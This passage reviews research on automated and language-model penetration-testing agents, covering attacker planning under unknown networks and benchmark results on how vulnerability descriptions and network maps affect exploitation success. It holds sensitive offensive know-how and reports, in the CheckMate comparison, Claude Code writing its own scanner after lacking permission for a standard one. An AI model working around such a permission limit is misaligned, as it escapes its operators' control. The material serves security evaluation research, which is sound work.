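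Anyone running the experiment would also need to check what the list of available actions reveals to the attacker. In their training runs, Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues removed exploits that did not fit a host's operating system and software. If this filter uses the host's true configuration rather than only what the attacker has discovered, the attacker can see from the list which exploits could work. It would then have less reason to scan, and its score would no longer measure how well it copes without that information.

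## How do agents plan while they are still discovering the network?

The POMDP and contingent planning models hide what the hosts run but not which hosts exist, although researchers present both models as realistic alternatives to full knowledge. A real outsider who has just taken over W in the four-host network does not yet know that F, P and D exist.

### Hosts that nobody can list in advance

When the configuration of host P is unknown, a planner can list the operating systems P might run and prepare for each one. To prepare for an undiscovered host in the same way, it must already have a name for that host.

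The earlier count of 65,536 possible maps assumed that the attacker knew there were four hosts. With n hosts, there are n² possible links, including those from the internet, and so 2^(n²) possible maps. Five hosts give about 33.6 million maps, and ten give about 10^30. A modeller can keep the list finite by limiting the number of hosts and using placeholders, such as "host 1" to "host 50", each of which may or may not exist. But the attacker also discovers accounts, passwords and shared folders, which would need placeholders too.

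Miller, Alford and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Adversary Emulation*, argue against listing every possible network. They worked at MITRE, an American research organisation, on Caldera, one of the four tools in Holm and Helgeson's comparison. Caldera imitates a real intruder from the first foothold to the final goal. Its developers wanted it to run without the user entering a network map, or even a list of possible maps.

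The uncertainty an attacker faces can be bounded or unbounded. An exploit raises two yes-or-no questions, whether the target is vulnerable and whether the attempt worked, so the uncertainty is bounded and a planner can prepare a branch for every answer. A vulnerability scan is also bounded, because the attacker can only use the flaws that its own tools cover. Collecting the login credentials stored on a workstation involves unbounded uncertainty. The attacker may find none, some that it can use at once, or some for accounts it didn't know existed, and it often finds a mixture. A planner could include a branch for finding credentials, but it could not fill in the next step, which depends on whose credentials they are and which hosts accept them.

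Miller and colleagues write the full planning problem as π = ⟨P, A, I, G⟩, where P is the set of statements that can be true or false, A the actions, I the starting state and G the goal. At step i of the attack, the attacker is working on a smaller problem,

πᵢ = ⟨Fᵢ, A, I, G⟩, with Fᵢ ⊆ P,

where Fᵢ contains only the statements that the attacker knows exist. In a POMDP, the attacker has all of P and is unsure which statements are true. Here it is also missing some of the statements. If it discovers an account called Joe, then "Joe is an administrator" enters Fᵢ. The attacker still doesn't know whether this is true, but before the discovery it could not even have asked.

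In one of their examples, a planner with full knowledge of the network finds a five-step route: collect credentials on the first workstation, use them to log in to a second and then a third, collect more there, and log in to the target. At the start, the real attacker knows of one workstation and no accounts, so it can carry out the first step but cannot yet specify the second.

### Planning, acting and planning again

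Miller and colleagues conclude that the attacker should look for the best next action instead of a complete plan. All the methods they tried use the same loop:

1. Update the record of known facts.
2. Find the actions whose preconditions hold.
3. Build several plausible plans that start with these actions.
4. Give each plan a score.
5. Carry out only the first action of the best plan.
6. Observe the result, then stop if the goal is reached or return to step 1.

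The score of a plan with actions a₁ to aₙ is

S = R(a₁)/1 + R(a₂)/2 + … + R(aₙ)/n,

where R is a reward that the designer sets for each type of action. If discovering hosts earns 2 and taking a host earns 10, then discovering first and taking second scores 2 + 5 = 7, while the reverse order scores 10 + 1 = 11. The attacker will therefore take a host that is already within reach before it looks for more. The reward is the same for every host, so this score alone gives no reason to prefer P to F.

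The third step is the difficult one, because a useful plan has to continue into parts of the network that the attacker hasn't seen. The first version of the program made up a complete network that agreed with the known facts, planned an attack on it, and recorded the first action of the best plan. It repeated this with many made-up networks, then carried out the action it had recorded most often. In simulations, this did better than working through the actions in a fixed order or choosing an action without making a plan. But inventing whole networks was slow and introduced many wrong guesses. A second version filled in only small gaps next to what the attacker already knew, such as who administers a known host, and performed significantly better.

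Both versions account for what the attacker does not know, since the invented networks are a rough substitute for a belief, but they can undervalue gathering information. In the earlier example, one of eight machines is vulnerable and the attacker has four steps. Each invented network specifies which machine is vulnerable, so the best plan within it is to attack that machine immediately. The votes would be spread over eight exploits and a scan would get none, although three scans followed by one exploit always succeed. To avoid this, the designer has to give scanning a high reward or make it a precondition for the exploit. Miller and colleagues' model requires the attacker to discover some facts before using them, which partly solves the problem.

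Neither version was practical for Caldera itself. Its records were so detailed that inventing a single running process meant choosing values for 15 fields. The developers replaced the guesswork with a search through all sequences of actions up to a fixed length. In this search, the action that discovers hosts always adds one blank host to the record. An attacker at W can therefore plan to discover a host and then move to it before it knows that F or P exists.

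This is a neat way to plan past a discovery, but the planner assumes that looking always finds something useful. It does not weigh the chance of finding nothing against the effort of the attempt. Aiming the attack at a particular host, such as D, would also take a lot of manual work on the rewards. Caldera took complete control of the laboratory networks its developers set up, but they ran no rigorous trials, so the evidence is thin. The search also becomes much slower as plans get longer.

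Replanning matters less when the attacker can collect most of the facts before it starts. *Automated Post-Exploitation Attack Chain Exploration* describes APEX, a program for an attacker who has an ordinary account on a single Unix machine and wants more access. APEX reads the machine's users, file permissions, scheduled tasks and software versions without changing anything, then uses this snapshot to produce several plans in case one fails. On 291 cloud machines, it found nine previously unreported routes to higher privileges. This approach works because most of what matters on a single machine is visible from the start, except what the ordinary account cannot read. In the four-host network, however, scanning from W will not reveal what D runs.

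### Learning from simulated networks

A reinforcement learning program learns from thousands of simulated attacks which actions tend to work, so it does not need a list of possible networks while it attacks. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* introduced a simulator for this training that later researchers built on. Jonathon Schwartz wrote the thesis in 2018 under Hanna Kurniawati's supervision and posted it publicly in 2019. In his tests, the simulator ran at least 17,000 actions per second on a laptop, compared with about four scans per second between two virtual machines.

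Schwartz gave the attacker the topology but not the services on each machine. The state records whether each machine is reachable or under the attacker's control, and marks each service as present, absent or unknown. A scan changes "unknown" to "present" or "absent". Because the attacker's ignorance is part of the state, Schwartz could use an MDP even though the real configurations were hidden. The number of states grows roughly as 3^(E × M), for E services and M machines. The state does not include the firewall rules, which the attacker has to learn from failed exploits.

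Three learning methods each trained for two minutes on a network of 16 machines and then attacked the same network 30 more times. Schwartz repeated this for three network layouts, and all three methods got close to the highest possible reward. On one layout, the best runs of two methods scored 17. The two valuable machines were worth 10 each, every action subtracted 1 from the score, and at least three exploits were necessary, so a run that scored 17 could not have included a scan. The programs had memorized the hidden configurations during training, so they could choose the right exploits even though their records were blank at the start of each attack.

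Simon and colleagues prevented this by generating a new network for every attack. Versions of their program that remembered earlier results in different ways also learned different ways of attacking.

| What the program had to work with | How it attacked after training |
|---|---|
| The latest result only | Mixed all types of action and needed far more steps |
| A fixed number of recent results | Scanned a little, and mostly tried exploits one after another |
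| The latest result and a record of everything found so far | Scanned first, then chose an exploit that matched |
| A compressed memory that it learned to maintain (LSTM) | Scanned, but needed almost twice as many steps |
| A memory that can look back at individual past results (Transformer-XL) | Never scanned, and tried every exploit in turn |

The recent-results, full-record and Transformer-XL memory versions all needed about 15 to 20 steps to take full control of two sensitive hosts, although only one of them relied mainly on scanning. Their step counts were similar because the simulated world was small. Each host ran one of two operating systems and one of two services, so only one of the four exploits for getting in could work. Ignoring the 10% of exploits that failed by chance, an attacker that tries them in random order needs 2.5 attempts on average. An attacker that scans for the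 operating system and the service and then uses the right exploit needs three steps. Scanning is therefore slightly slower here, but its total cost is lower. A scan had a cost of 1 and an exploit a cost of 3, so the total is 5 with scanning and 7.5 on average without it.

Five operating systems and ten services would give 50 exploits, and finding the one that works by trying them in random order would take 25.5 attempts on average. The scanning attacker would still need three steps. So scanning would help much more on a real network than on Simon and colleagues' networks, and a test that counted only steps would not have shown the difference.

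They also tested the policies on unseen networks. When the version with the full record trained on only four fixed networks, it earned an average reward of 195 on those four but failed badly on 100 new ones. When it trained on a new network each time, it earned 167 on both the training and the unseen networks, which is good evidence that varied training prevents memorisation. But the unseen networks came from the same generator, with five to eight hosts and the same software, and the policies learned patterns specific to it. Four of the five versions did best on networks with exactly seven hosts, probably because the generator always put the seventh host in a predictable place.

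The topology is only partly unknown in these experiments. The program's input has room for eight hosts, with empty rows for hosts that it has not found or that do not exist, so this is a version of the placeholder method. A ninth host would have no row and no actions. The record also uses zero both for a service that a scan failed to find and for one that the program never looked for. Schwartz's simulator distinguished these two cases.

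The version with the full record accounts for missing information, because it scans before any exploit has failed. It scans because scanning led to better results in training, not because it calculates what the scan might reveal about the present network. The version that tries every exploit in turn gains information only from failed exploits. We cannot tell from a program's success rate alone which behavior it has learned, or predict from either behavior what it would do when it met an unfamiliar kind of host.

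### Joining a language model to a planner

A language model can read scan output and use a host, account or program that no modeller listed beforehand, but it is weak at keeping to a plan over many steps. In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied this weakness and built CheckMate, a system that gives part of the planning to a classical planner.

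CheckMate has a library of predefined actions, mostly existing scanning and attack tools, with preconditions in the style of PDDL. Some actions have effects that are known in advance. Others, such as a port scan, have an effect that stays blank until the action has run. The system then repeats these steps:

1. The planner checks whether the known facts and effects already lead to the goal. If they do, the system carries out that plan.
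2. Otherwise, the planner works out which actions in the library are reachable and lists the next step towards each.
3. A language model chooses one action from the list.
4. A language model agent runs the tool, with the planner filling in details such as the target's address.
5. Fixed rules or a language model translate the output into facts the planner can use, and these facts may make new actions available.

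The planner therefore determines which actions are possible, but the language model chooses the next one until the planner can find a complete route to the goal.

Wang and colleagues tested CheckMate on 120 targets from Vulhub, a public collection of deliberately vulnerable software. They compared it with four published penetration-testing agents and three general coding agents. The strongest of these was Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5. CheckMate reached an interactive session on the target in 88% of its attempts, and they report that it improved on Claude Code's success rates by more than 20%. The other systems rarely reached a working exploit.

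On 20 targets that both systems could compromise, CheckMate's runs cost $0.68 and lasted 7.75 minutes on average, both less than half of Claude Code's averages. When both systems attacked each target three times, CheckMate succeeded every time, while Claude Code failed at least once on a quarter of the targets. In one case CheckMate needed three steps, while Claude Code took 26 as it abandoned a standard scan because it lacked permission, wrote its own scanner, and kept switching between half-finished lines of attack.

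Wang and colleagues also tested Claude Code with two substitutes for CheckMate's design: a searchable database of more than 14,000 tools, and a structured file in which the agent kept its own plan. On 20 targets, every method gained access at least once, so the results show differences in cost, time and consistency, but not in what the agents could ultimately do. CheckMate was the cheapest and fastest. This comparison still does not isolate the planner's effect, because both substitutes also lacked the predefined actions. A version that kept those actions and let the language model choose freely among them would have been a better comparison.

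The advantage may also shrink as language models improve. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five earlier agents on 104 web security tasks. With the older GPT-4o model, the agents solved 27% to 39% of the tasks, depending on their design. With GPT-5, they solved 40% to 49%, so the choice of design mattered less.

For unknown networks, the bigger limitation is that each Vulhub target is a single application, so CheckMate had to discover what the target ran but had no network to explore. Its planner also cannot plan beyond a scan until the scan has run, because the scan's effect is blank until then, whereas Caldera's planner can continue planning with a blank host. Any judgement about what a scan is likely to reveal has to come from the language model, and the planner cannot detect when that judgement is poor.

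This also weakens the conclusion CheckMate draws when it fails. If it runs out of actions without reaching the goal, its algorithm reports that the target is unsolvable. Shmaryahu and colleagues could justify a similar conclusion because their attacker had a complete list of the possible networks. CheckMate has shown only that its own actions could not reach the goal from the facts it found.

### Which lead should the agent follow?

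Most of the recent attackers based on language models also replan as they learn. *MazeRunner* (2026) describes a system that can repair a failed task, add tasks for new clues, or drop a dead end and return to an earlier point. *Environment-Grounded Multi-Agent Workflow for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2026) describes one that adds each discovered host and service to a graph and uses the graph in its next round of planning. The graph helps an agent remember what it has found. But if a firewall hides D from a scan, D is absent from the graph, and the language model has to infer that something is missing.

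To find out where such agents go wrong, Deng and colleagues read the records of 200 failed attacks by the five earlier agents. They put 42% of the failures down to missing tools or knowledge. The other 58% happened even though the agent had what it needed:

- In 18%, the agent forgot something it had found, such as a password.
- In 16%, it committed to one lead too early and missed easier ones.
- In 12%, it went on exploring and never attacked.
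- In 12%, it completed separate steps but failed to combine them.

Deng and colleagues argue that these failures have a common cause: the agents cannot estimate how hard a lead will be. An agent that cannot tell whether a route needs three more steps or 30 has no good reason to leave it or to stay. Their own agent, PentestGPT v2, calculates a difficulty index for each lead:

difficulty = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S).

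H is the estimated number of remaining steps, scaled so that the shortest open lead gets 0 and the longest gets 1. E is the strength of the evidence, C is the share of the language model's working memory already in use, and S is the success rate on this lead so far. The agent gathers more information when the index is above 0.6 and attacks when it is below 0.3. In between, the language model decides. The agent drops the lead if the index is still above 0.8 after three attempts.

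Suppose a lead is pure speculation (E = 0.3) and has the longest route (H = 1), with C = 0.25 and S = 0.5. Its difficulty is 0.30 + 0.21 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.66, so the agent investigates further. If it then confirms a vulnerability with an available exploit (E = 0.8) and the route is now the shortest (H = 0), the difficulty falls to 0.21 and the agent attacks. The language model's estimates of the remaining steps were off by 4.2 steps on average, but it was fairly good at ranking leads from short to long. H therefore uses only relative values.

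Deng and colleagues added the parts of their agent one at a time, using the GPT-5.2 model:

| Version | Web tasks solved | Single machines taken, of 13 | Hosts taken in a five-host network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With better tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With the difficulty index and a search tree | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With a separate memory for findings | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Only the last column involves moving through a network, and better tools made no difference there. What helped was choosing between leads and remembering what the agent had found, much as in Simon and colleagues' simulations. The gains were small, at one extra host per stage, and the index and the search tree were added together, so the table doesn't isolate the index's contribution. As expected, the agent switched leads sooner, after an average of 5.1 steps on the 13 single machines, compared with 12.4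 for the original PentestGPT.

PentestGPT v2 has the most explicit rule of these systems for handling missing information. When its evidence is weak, it gathers more before attacking. Its index measures how weak the evidence is but does not estimate, as a POMDP would, whether any available scan could improve it. On the one machine the agent never compromised, the way in was a custom protocol with no public documentation. The agent found the protocol but dropped the lead after three failed attempts, because the index gives the same high value to a hopeless route and to one that is merely unfamiliar.

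Misleading evidence is a separate problem. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, compared 13 open-source agents and two simple baselines on web security challenges. Six of the agents could look up attack techniques in a knowledge base, and removing it significantly improved three of them. One agent's score rose from 42 to 57. In the logs, the retrieved material often did not fit the target, so the agents pursued the wrong attack. Eight of the 13 agents also mistook other text for the secret string that proves success, or stopped early because they wrongly concluded that they had found it. Replanning after every observation cannot correct this error, because an agent that believes it has reached the goal stops making observations.

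## How much does a description of the vulnerability help an AI agent?

Many tests of AI agents use a single program or website instead of a network. The agent has no topology to discover, so the most useful information a tester can give or withhold is usually a description of the vulnerability. In early tests, agents with the description did far better than agents without it. By November 2026 the difference had almost disappeared on some tests, though the reason is less clear.

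### Zero-day and one-day settings

A publicly disclosed vulnerability usually gets an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, with an identifier and a short description. A one-day vulnerability is public, but some systems still lack the patch, so an attacker can read about it and look for an unpatched system. A zero-day vulnerability is unknown to the people running the system and has no published description, so the attacker has to discover it.

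Testers can imitate both situations with the same vulnerability by giving the agent the description in the one-day setting and withholding it in the zero-day setting. The vulnerability is nearly always an old one with a CVE entry, so even in the zero-day setting, the model's training data may have included a description of it. Some researchers also use "one-day" for tests that supply the patched version of a program instead of a description and leave the agent to work out what the patch changed.

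### The first comparisons

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, collected 15 vulnerabilities in websites, Python packages and container management software. When given a description of each vulnerability, an agent running GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87%) in at least one of five attempts. Without the descriptions, it exploited one (7%). Nine other language models exploited none, even with the descriptions.

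The descriptions helped GPT-4 even with some vulnerabilities that it could find by itself. Without them, it identified the right vulnerability in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. With them, it failed on only two of the 15, so it must have exploited at least two of the four that it had identified but failed to exploit without a description.

The agent took an average of 24.3 actions with the description and 21.3 without it, so it did not search for longer when it had more to find. This suggests that much of the description's 80-point advantage came from the agent's poor searching, which a better agent could avoid.

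A largely overlapping group of researchers tested this idea in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024). In their team, one agent explores a website and makes a plan, a second chooses which specialists to send, and each specialist looks for a particular kind of flaw. Without descriptions, the team exploited 42% of 14 web vulnerabilities in at least one of five attempts, twice the rate of a single GPT-4 agent. A single agent given the descriptions reached about 75%, so using a team narrowed the gap between working with and without descriptions from about 54 percentage points to about 33.

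All 14 vulnerabilities became public after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have remembered their CVE entries. The result is therefore good evidence that better searching can replace part of a description. However, the specialists also had documents about their kinds of flaw, and without those documents the team's success rate on single attempts fell by more than half. The team never received the vulnerability descriptions, so the experiment does not show how much they would have helped it.

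### When an easier flaw also counts

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications. An agent succeeded if it achieved any one of eight goals, such as reading a secret file, changing the database or logging in as the administrator. The best success rate was 25% when agents were given a description of the vulnerability and 13% when they were not. These two rates may come from different agents, so the difference between them is not necessarily how much the description helps any one agent.

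One agent, AutoGPT, did better without the description. According to its logs, it had found easier vulnerabilities than the one described. In a payroll application, for example, the CVE entry concerned one page, but AutoGPT got in through a weakness in the login form. An accurate description can lower an imperfect agent's score by directing it to a harder target. Chance may also have contributed to the difference, since a single task out of the 40 changes the score by 2.5 percentage points.

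How much a description helps depends heavily on whether the test accepts other flaws. Suppose a program has four flaws that are equally easy to find, and an agent always finds one of them at random. If the test accepts any flaw, the agent succeeds 100% of the time with or without a description. If the test accepts only one particular flaw, the agent succeeds 25% of the time without a description and 100% with it. The information advantage is therefore 0 or 75 percentage points depending on the rule, even though the agent searches equally well in both cases.

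Liu and colleagues tested agents on single websites as well as on their cyber ranges, and some agents reported real vulnerabilities that were missing from the answer key, including a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a widely used program for generating images and other media with AI. Most agents in these tests also did much better when they were given the addresses of the vulnerable pages, which suggests that finding the right page was a major obstacle.

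On CVE-Bench, the gap is now almost gone. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits an attack into stages and explores up to three routes at once. Running GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, it solved 39 of the 40 tasks without the description and all 40 with it, with one attempt at each task. Because both scores are close to the maximum, the benchmark can no longer show much about the value of a description. The description might still save time or money, just as full knowledge still saved steps in the eight-machine example after it had stopped affecting success. The two studies also set very different limits, with the 2025 agents running GPT-4o for at most 30 rounds and the 2026 system having up to eight hours per task.

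### CyberGym's four information levels

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger benchmark, with 1,507 tasks based on vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. The agent has to write an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the patched version. It does not have to take control of anything. The benchmark has four information levels, each adding to the one before.

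| Level | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The source code of the vulnerable version |
| 1 | Also a short description of the vulnerability, typically about 24 words long |
| 2 | Also a report of the crash that a known working input causes |
| 3 | Also the patch and the patched source code |

An agent running GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of tasks at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1. The crash report and the patch raised its success rate much further. Because the levels are cumulative, these results do not measure how much the patch would have helped an agent without a description or a crash report.

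CyberGym's scoring is much stricter than CVE-Bench's about which flaw counts. An agent gets no credit for an input that also crashes the patched version, even if it has found something new. In the original experiments, 759 inputs crashed patched versions, and the researchers examined them and found nine previously unknown vulnerabilities and 18 incomplete patches. An agent at level 0 cannot know which flaw the test is about, so the description at level 1 helps partly by identifying the flaw that earns credit.

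An agent given the description can usually find the right code. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, ran 12 versions of small models on ten CyberGym tasks at level 1. In almost every run they examined, including the failures, the agent named the vulnerable function and correctly explained the flaw. Yet each version succeeded in only 12 to 21 of its 30 runs, because the agents often could not turn the explanation into a working input.

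### Do the descriptions match the flaws?

CyberGym's results depend on each description matching the flaw the task is meant to test. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) checked all 1,507 tasks by comparing the description, the patch and both versions of the program with the flaw behind the original crash report. They found inconsistencies in 338 tasks, or 22%.

| Inconsistency | Tasks | Possible effect |
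|---|---|---|
| The patched version still has a flaw that fits the description | 205 | A reasonable input crashes both versions and earns no credit |
| The description and the patch both concern a different flaw | 110 | The description sends the agent to the wrong flaw |
| Only the description is misleading | 14 | The agent may search in the wrong place |
| Only the patch is unrelated | 9 | The patch may mislead an agent at level 3 |

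Ding and Wu also ran GLM-5.3 on every task at level 1. It passed 85.3% of them, compared with 22.0% for the best model in the original study. They then checked which flaw each successful input had triggered. In 89 cases it was not the target flaw, and in ten the evidence was insufficient. Counting only confirmed hits on the target lowers the score to 78.8%.

An input can trigger the wrong flaw and still pass because the patched version may contain several unrelated fixes. This happened in 3.7% of the passes on tasks with no known inconsistency, and in 40% of the passes on the 110 tasks where the description and patch concerned another flaw. In some of the latter passes, the agent may have followed the description exactly.

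These errors also affect comparisons between levels. On the 110 tasks, the level 1 description is for the wrong flaw, so CyberGym probably understates how much an accurate description would help. The crash report at level 2 reveals the right flaw, so part of the improvement between the two levels may come from correcting the description. The audit alone is not enough to estimate the size of these effects, because Ding and Wu tested one model once, at a single level. Their labels also came mainly from a language model. Human reviewers checked a sample of 90 labels for the task materials and changed only two, but nobody has independently checked the judgements about which flaw each input triggered.

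Showing that descriptions have become less valuable on CyberGym would require the same model's score at level 0 as well as its high score at level 1.

### Adding a description to a patched program

Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CYBERBINGYM*, built 100 tasks from CyberGym and its sources, with the source code removed. The agent receives the vulnerable and patched versions as compiled programs, without the original names and comments. It must first trigger the flaw with an input that crashes only the vulnerable version. A separate part of the score depends on whether it can exploit the program to read a secret file. The researchers then varied what they gave two agents, Kimi Code running Kimi K3 and Codex running GPT-5.6.

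| Agent | Information added | Tasks | Triggered the flaw | Read the secret file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi | Description | 50 | 64% → 70% | 0% → 2% |
| Codex | Description | 50 | 90% → 86% | 24% → 20% |
| Codex | Patched program | 20 | 55% → 90% | 10% → 25% |

With the description, Kimi triggered the flaw on three more tasks and Codex on two fewer. Differences this small could easily be chance, because results vary between runs. When Codex attempted 20 tasks three times each, it triggered the flaw in 68% of runs, but at least once on 90% of the tasks. These results are not good evidence that the description harmed Codex or helped Kimi overall.

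A description of the vulnerability helped in individual cases. On one task, Kimi used the description to find the right code and completed an exploit in 2.6 hours for about $9. Without it, Kimi spent 10.7 hours and about $56 on other ideas and failed. Codex finished about 13% sooner on average with descriptions, though its average cost rose slightly.

Both agents had the patched program throughout the comparison of descriptions. They could often find the flaw by comparing the patched and vulnerable versions, so the description could add little. Wijayadi and colleagues did not test an agent that had the description but not the patched program, so their results do not show how much a description helps on its own.

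Giving Codex the patched program made a much larger difference, although this comparison used only 20 tasks. Codex triggered the flaw on 18 of them with the patched program and on 11 without it. The patched program showed where the code had changed, and it also let Codex check that an input crashed only the vulnerable version, which is the test's condition for credit. Some of the improvement may therefore come from checking answers before submitting them. An attacker with a released update could run the same check, but would have less reason to care whether the input also crashed the new version.

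The researchers also had Codex label the records of the 26 successful exploits in the main experiment to see how patches contributed. In 17 cases, the comparison led directly to the flaw that the agent exploited. In seven others, it influenced the search less directly. In four of those seven, Codex judged the patched flaw too weak to use and looked for another. A description of one flaw may therefore be a poor guide for an agent trying to find the best way to take control of a program.

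### Why has the gap narrowed?

Agents have almost certainly become better at searching for flaws. On the 20 tasks without the patched program, Codex triggered the target flaw 55% of the time without a description or source code. GPT-4.1 had succeeded 3.5% of the time at CyberGym's level 0, where it had the source code. The tasks differ, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

*HoF-Bench* (2026) provides similar evidence from 95 recent vulnerabilities that the security company AISLE credits to its own AI systems. Cheaper, less capable models found most of them again from the source code, although no single run found that many. For each model, four runs together found roughly 12 to 20 more vulnerabilities than one run. An agent without a description can therefore make up for some of the missing information by trying repeatedly. But these vulnerabilities may be unusually easy for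 AI to find, since an AI system had already found every one.

The tasks also contain hints besides the description. Every program in these benchmarks has a flaw that somebody has already triggered, so the agent knows that searching is worthwhile, whereas a real attacker might spend days on software with no usable flaw. CVE-Bench gives the agent the application's address and a list of goals, at least one of which is known to be achievable. CyberGym supplies the program to attack and reports whether each input crashes it. Comparing results with and without the description cannot measure how much these hints help, because both versions of the task contain them.

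A description also adds little if a model has already learned about the vulnerability in training. The vulnerabilities in CVE-Bench became public in May and June 2024, so the training data of a model released in 2026 probably includes text about many of them. CyberGym's vulnerabilities became public between 2017 and April 2025, and recent models may have learned about those as well.

A common test for memorization compares success rates on vulnerabilities published before and after a model's training data ends. The original CyberGym study did this for four models and found no statistically significant difference. This is a weak test at level 1 because the description already supplies much of what the model might have memorized. At level 0, GPT-4.1 succeeded on five of the 142 newer vulnerabilities, or 3.5%, the same as its rate on the whole benchmark. Five successes are too few for a precise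 comparison, but they give no sign of a large memorization effect. *PentestEval* (2025) also reports no consistent advantage on older vulnerabilities.

Newer vulnerabilities may differ from older ones in ways unrelated to what a model remembers. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) warns that its comparison by date would rest on only three recent vulnerabilities, so differences in difficulty or operating system could look like an effect of memory. The benchmark can also withhold an input that triggers the flaw, but this does not remove what a model remembers about the flaw.

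A better approach is to keep the vulnerability the same and hide which software it is in. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, did this with 132 flaws in the rules applications use to decide who may do what. They changed product names, web addresses and other identifying details, then checked that each flaw still worked. The agents never received a description. When the researchers restored the identifying details for 20 of the flaws, the success rate rose from 21% to 41%.

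Knowing the name of the software can therefore help an agent a great deal. In nearly a third of the attempts with the name visible, the agent referred to specific knowledge of the product. Some of this could be general knowledge of how the product works, so remembering a particular vulnerability may not explain the whole increase. A real attacker can often learn the name from a scan. Knowledge of old CVE entries is useful against unpatched systems, but it would not help an agent find a flaw that nobody has reported.

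With the names hidden, the best agent found the flaw in only 23% of its attempts. These flaws are subtle, and each attempt was limited to 20 minutes and $5, so the result is not directly comparable with the near-perfect scores on CVE-Bench. It does show that recent agents can still have difficulty finding a flaw without a description.

Testers can rule out remembered CVE entries by using vulnerabilities that are not yet public. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) includes several that its researchers had reported privately and that had no public advisory or fix at the time of the test. The researchers used them to compare how well agents attack software with how well they repair it. Running the attacks with and without a description would show how much the description helps an agent that cannot have read about the flaw before.

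## How much does a map of the network help an AI agent?

An agent that can exploit a vulnerability still has to find the vulnerable host and a route to it. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a map of the network's topology did not improve agents' average scores, although it should help with the route. Adding a list of vulnerabilities and other weaknesses did improve them. The tests ran six agents on the eight AgentCyberRange networks, first with only the entry address, then with the map added, and then with the list added as well.

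### What the map and the list revealed

A typical AgentCyberRange network has about 20 hosts in three to seven subnetworks. Traffic between subnetworks has to pass through a few pivot hosts, which each belong to more than one subnetwork.

Liu and colleagues published a sample of the agents' instructions. In this sample, the map gives the address range of each subnetwork and identifies the pivot hosts. It is only a partial topology because it leaves out all other hosts. It also contains no configurations. The list gives the addresses of vulnerable hosts, the software and versions they run, and their weaknesses.

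The list therefore reveals part of the configuration and separates useful hosts from decoys. Since 113 of the 156 hosts are decoys, an agent picking at random would have only a 28% chance of choosing a host on an intended attack path. The map identifies the pivot hosts but does not otherwise help with this choice.

### Results for the six agents

Each agent attacked every network three times at each information level, with a limit of 500 steps and two hours per attempt. The table shows the average percentage of targets each agent took.

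| Model | Entry address only | With the map | With the map and the list | Change from the map | Change from the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 32.5% | 46.3% | +0.8 | +13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0% | 10.6% | 30.1% | −4.5 | +19.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.4% | 10.6% | 14.7% | −0.8 | +4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.2% | 10.6% | 16.2% | −1.6 | +5.7 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 13.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% | 0.0 | +4.9 |
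| Kimi-2.6 | 5.7% | 6.5% | 13.0% | +0.8 | +6.5 |

The map lowered the score by an average of 0.9 percentage points, and the list then raised it by 9.1 points. The results were similar when a target counted as taken if any of the three attempts succeeded, with an average change of zero from the map and a gain of 13.4 points from the list.

A single attempt at each level would have overstated the map's effect. In its first attempts, GPT-5.5 took 31.7% of the targets with the entry address, 39.0% with the map and 46.3% with the list, so the map would have appeared to account for half of the improvement. Over three attempts, it accounted for almost none.

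The map's apparent harm to Claude Opus 4.7 is also doubtful. The model's attempts with the map lasted 70 minutes on average, compared with 92 minutes without it and 95 minutes with the list. The model also refused to continue in 12 attempts, which Liu and colleagues left out of its scores. If refusals were more common on some networks or at some levels, its three scores do not cover the same mix of targets.

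There is little evidence that the map saved time, which it could have done without raising the score. GPT-5.5's attempts initially averaged 85 minutes, and became about four minutes shorter with the map and another seven minutes shorter with the list. The other models show no consistent pattern.

### Why the map helped so little

An agent cannot use a map of the inner network until it has taken control of a host at the entrance. It can then learn much of the topology without a map, because that host's network settings show which subnetworks it belongs to, and a scan shows which hosts on them respond. This resembles the eight-machine example, where full knowledge did not improve the best searcher's chance of success when there were enough steps for every scan.

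The agents had more trouble deciding what to do with the hosts they found. Liu and colleagues read a selection of failed attempts and found that the agents spent many steps on hosts with no usable weakness. An experienced tester would prioritize hosts that expose promising services, hold passwords or lead to something valuable. The agents did this poorly, and a map that does not mark the decoys could do little to help.

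The agents also missed connections that no network map would show. In one failed case, the intended attack started with a company wiki. The agent had to search the wiki for a password to the company's code repository, read the source code of another application there, and find a new flaw in it. The agents took control of the wiki but did not search it systematically, so they never found the password. Liu and colleagues also ran PentestGPT v2, which Deng and colleagues designed to choose better between leads, on the cases that every other agent had failed, and it failed them too.

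GPT-5.5 could sometimes link such steps. In its best attempt on one network, it dismissed an empty data store at the entrance, broke into a reporting application, and found an administrator's password for a host in the next subnetwork. From there it reached a third subnetwork and compromised another host, but never obtained the password for the last host. It already had a network route to that host, so a map would not have helped.

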